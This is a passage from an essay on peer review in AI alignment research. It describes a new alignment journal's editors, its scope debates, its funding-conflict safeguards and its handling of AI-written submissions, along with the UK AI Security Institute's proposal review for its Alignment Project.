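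The boards include several people who have already checked arguments of this kind. Kosoy, who helped correct Turner's first power-seeking post, is a senior editor, and Christiano, whose organization ran the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, is an adviser. Their expertise should help with the shortage of qualified reviewers. But the people running the journal come largely from one research community and may share the same blind spots, so it is important to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, as the editors intend.

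### Objections from readers

When the editors announced the journal, one commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, including work whose ideas weren't yet clear even to its author. An editor replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. But he also said there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and suggested that someone compile a list of good examples. The commenter's first suggestion was Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT).

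The journal's scope now includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and the philosopher Seth Lazar is a senior editor. The most speculative work is still unlikely to qualify, because an argument has to be precise before anyone can show that it is wrong. This is a reasonable rule for a journal, but it excludes work from the stage when researchers are still deciding what their terms should mean, which is where many faults in arguments about AI risk begin. Forums will probably remain the main place to discuss such early ideas.

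Another commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered the journal money, hoping to make tests of their models' capabilities more prestigious. An editor answered that such support probably wouldn't be worth the risk of bias, and would at least require disclosure and rules about conflicts of interest. He was more open to donations from individual employees. The first year's money comes mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has many donors. Staff ties to AI companies are another possible source of influence, since one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and one adviser works on safety at OpenAI. The journal allows an adviser to hear complaints against editors as an ombudsman.

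Several readers worried about a flood of poor papers written by AI. One proposed that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay the reviewers, and lose it if the paper was worthless. An editor liked the idea but thought universities would resist it. Another participant pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees and doesn't seem to have had this problem. For now, the editors expect to reject bad submissions by hand before reviewers see them, and they are developing AI tools for when that becomes too much work. They allow AI assistance but hold authors and reviewers responsible for what they submit.

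### Review before the work is done

A referee sees a paper only after months or years of work have gone into it. Funders can ask for expert criticism earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans, including their explanation of how the research would be useful. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals, and 60 projects received grants. The programme has £27 million available in total.

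The five criteria don't include correctness, because there is no result to check yet. But the proposal stage is the best time to ask whether a model resembles the systems it is supposed to describe. Turner accepted Ngo's objection to studying optimal policies only after years of work. The objection didn't depend on any detail of the proofs, and a grant reviewer could have raised it before Turner began. However, reviewers who look for feasible and actionable projects may reject one that would most likely end in a failed formalization, even though the Alignment Journal would now consider publishing that result.
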